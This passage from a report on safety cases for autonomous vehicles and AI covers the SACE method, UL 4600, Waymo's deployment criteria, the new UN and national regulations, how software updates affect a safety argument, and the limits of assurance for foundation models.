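SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, and it covers work before deployment but not the management of safety afterwards. It also concentrates on one autonomous system at a time, so a team could follow it and still overlook a fleet-wide problem such as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut. Hawkins and colleagues say that case studies and experiments are planned, so support for the method rests more on its reasoning than on any measured reduction in accidents.

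### Lists of topics and box-ticking

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, lists topics a safety case must address but does not prescribe the design. Nouri and colleagues describe it as focused on the system level. A company with separate modules and a company with one end-to-end network could both use it, though they would need different evidence for many topics.

A list like this can remind a team of something it forgot, such as fire suppression on the Nimrod. It can also encourage box-ticking. An engineer might write "see test report 14" under "people hidden by parked vehicles" and move on, and an auditor who checks only that every heading has an entry would accept this.

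The standard offers a partial defence against box-ticking because it calls for an argument on each topic, so citing a report is not enough without explaining why the report settles the matter. Hawkins and colleagues similarly present their templates as a general form, not a mandatory structure, and expect a real safety case to need more detail. Both defences depend on a critical reader, who could ask what result would have made the team withdraw each claim. If nobody can answer, the team probably wrote the entry only to complete the form.

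### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo uses both hazard-based and whole-system evidence, on the grounds that no single measure can establish safety. Its paper *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms. Together, the criteria address whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well for the intended use and place, deals with known risks and has monitoring that can detect new ones.

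The criteria support a prediction, made before deployment, that the remaining risk will be acceptably low. Waymo then compares the prediction with the cars' performance on the road. This approach is sound as long as the company decides in advance what would count as a failed prediction, and Waymo says it sets risk targets beforehand.

Waymo's own people judge whether the cars meet the criteria. The post names a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board, and describes the participants as internal stakeholders. They know the system better than outsiders do, but they work for a company that wants to expand. If the August 2025 release that led cars to pass stopped school buses went through this review, the review missed the fault. That wouldn't show that the process is poor, since it may have stopped many other faults that never became public. An outside assessor with access to the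 rejected releases could judge the process much better than the public can.

### What regulators ask for

International rules are moving towards the same form of argument. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two texts on automated driving, though neither became binding on manufacturers that day. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

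NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the relevant agreement are expected to start a domestic process to adopt some or all of the global technical regulation, and must notify the UN if they decide they cannot. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a different agreement, in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object in a formal notice dated 30 July. Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026.

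Under the draft global regulation, as described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show in a safety case that they have identified and mitigated hazards and validated the whole driving system for its intended use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers also need a safety management system with independent audits, and must monitor their cars after deployment. Regulators can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

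The draft sets no numerical pass mark. It requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A rule this general can apply to designs that nobody has thought of yet, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the UN commission that hosts the forum, provides explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text, which should make such decisions more consistent.

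Two more documents come from standards bodies. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and Nouri and colleagues report that it defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from errors of the AI system. ISO/TS 5083 is broader, and its British edition is BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). BSI says it covers design, testing and activities after deployment for cars at Levels 3 and 4. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it came out, which leaves out many of the robotaxis now on the road.

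The European Union's binding 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer.

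The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving when Sidley wrote in March 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards. NHTSA encourages companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, and Nouri and colleagues counted 28 that had linked to one or to a page about their safety design. The agency can still investigate defects, as it has with Waymo, and states such as California can restrict driverless operation.

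| Rule or standard | Legal force in early December 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Risks from errors of the AI system |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Both hazards and whole-system evidence |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Binding only through national law | Both |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Both |
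| EU regulation of 2022 | Binding | Both |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with detail left to further rules | Mainly a whole-system standard of safety |
| US federal self-assessment | Voluntary | Both |

Work on the UN texts continues. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an October proposal from the European Commission for an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would address one of the gaps in a safety argument about a single car. The site's summary of the work plan gives January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts of the next amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs expects at least two rounds.

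### What an update does to the argument

Suppose the robotaxi's perception team installs the slower model from the earlier contract example, which adds 0.4 seconds of delay. At 16 mph, the car now needs 10.7 metres to stop instead of 7.8, so the stopping claim is false. The team can make it true again by lowering the speed cap to just under 13 mph. The brake tests are still valid because the brakes have not changed. If the new model had met the old contract, the team could have confined most of the rework to perception.

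Retraining a shared model may change prediction, planning and the readable outputs that support safety checks, so the team has reason to doubt earlier evidence about each of them. If a company also retrains its simulator and automatic critic from the same model, a better score could mean that the driver has improved or that the critic has become more lenient. The company could keep the old simulator and critic while it compares the old and new drivers, then check the new simulator and critic separately against recordings from the road.

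This favours modular designs less than it first appears to, because engineers can skip a test safely only if they know what depends on the changed module. Waymo's August 2025 change to prediction made a rule for making way dangerous, even though engineers had not edited the rule. If they had listed the two as independent in the safety argument, they would have kept the old evidence for that rule. A company with a large simulator may also find it cheaper to rerun every test than to work out which ones it can skip.

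Road evidence is harder to replace. Suppose the team needs the 3,000 failure-free encounters that rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If 1 trip in 100 includes the relevant situation, a fleet that makes half a million trips a week will collect them in about four days. If the situation occurs once in 100,000 trips, the fleet will need more than 11 years, and its software will have changed many times by then. For rare situations, the team has to argue that some of the old evidence still applies, or rely on simulation and test tracks. Adding up miles from successive versions assumes that no update made the car worse in that situation.

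In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) describe a seminar where safety specialists discussed how to keep such arguments current. The specialists wanted tools that update the evidence automatically, show which claims a change affects and keep pace with frequent releases. In the van example, software could track the share of people who first become visible less than 8 metres away and mark the stopping claim for review if it rises above 2%.

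The participants found that researchers disagree about what a safety case is for. Some treat its structure as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others regard it mainly as a way for people to communicate. Companies also use safety cases for different purposes and in different formats, which makes common tools hard to build. Automation can alert a team when a value crosses a limit, such as a distance of 8 metres, but somebody still has to consider whether that limit was right.

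In their 2025 review, Nouri and colleagues group the obstacles to rapid, safe updates into 11 clusters and conclude that several topics remain open. They also report that the safety community wants to bring continuous development and monitoring into ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. The UN rules avoid an even harder version of the problem. Bennett Jones explains that they do not allow a driving system to rely on modifying itself through learning in real time, so an approved system cannot change itself between releases.

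### When nobody can define the system

To write a safety case, engineers must be able to say what the system is, where it will operate and how it will behave. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, examine whether engineers can do this for AI. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system has to do, analyse hazards, set safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. Engineers then specify how the system will work, verify the specification and the finished product, and assemble the safety case.

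Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult because engineers rarely know how a learned component works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby find that the first five steps are also difficult for foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt to many uses. Engineers building a robotaxi can at least specify its streets, weather and speeds. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters or to control machinery, so it cannot complete a hazard analysis for either use.

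The boundary also matters for ordinary equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately, because the software's hazards depend on the aircraft around it. They warn against drawing the boundary around an algorithm and leaving out the people and services it works with. A highly capable AI system could make any boundary temporary, for example by writing new software or using tools its developers did not anticipate.

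*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as still at an early stage. It defines a safety case as applying to a given context. A developer could narrow that context by restricting a model to one application, but would then have to show that users and the model stay within the restriction.

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it only part of the traditional process because it omits hazard analysis and the check that safety requirements cover the hazards, as well as the overall safety case. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from faulty verification, and that investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not address all the hazards. This is a good reason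 to add the missing steps, but the record comes from conventional software, and verification could be much less reliable for learned systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby still favour safety cases for AI. They recommend that when engineers cannot establish enough confidence in a component, they add another to compensate, such as a guard that checks the first component's behaviour while it runs. A guard can enforce a stopping distance for a robotaxi, but for a general-purpose model, someone would first have to specify which outputs are dangerous in applications that may not exist yet.
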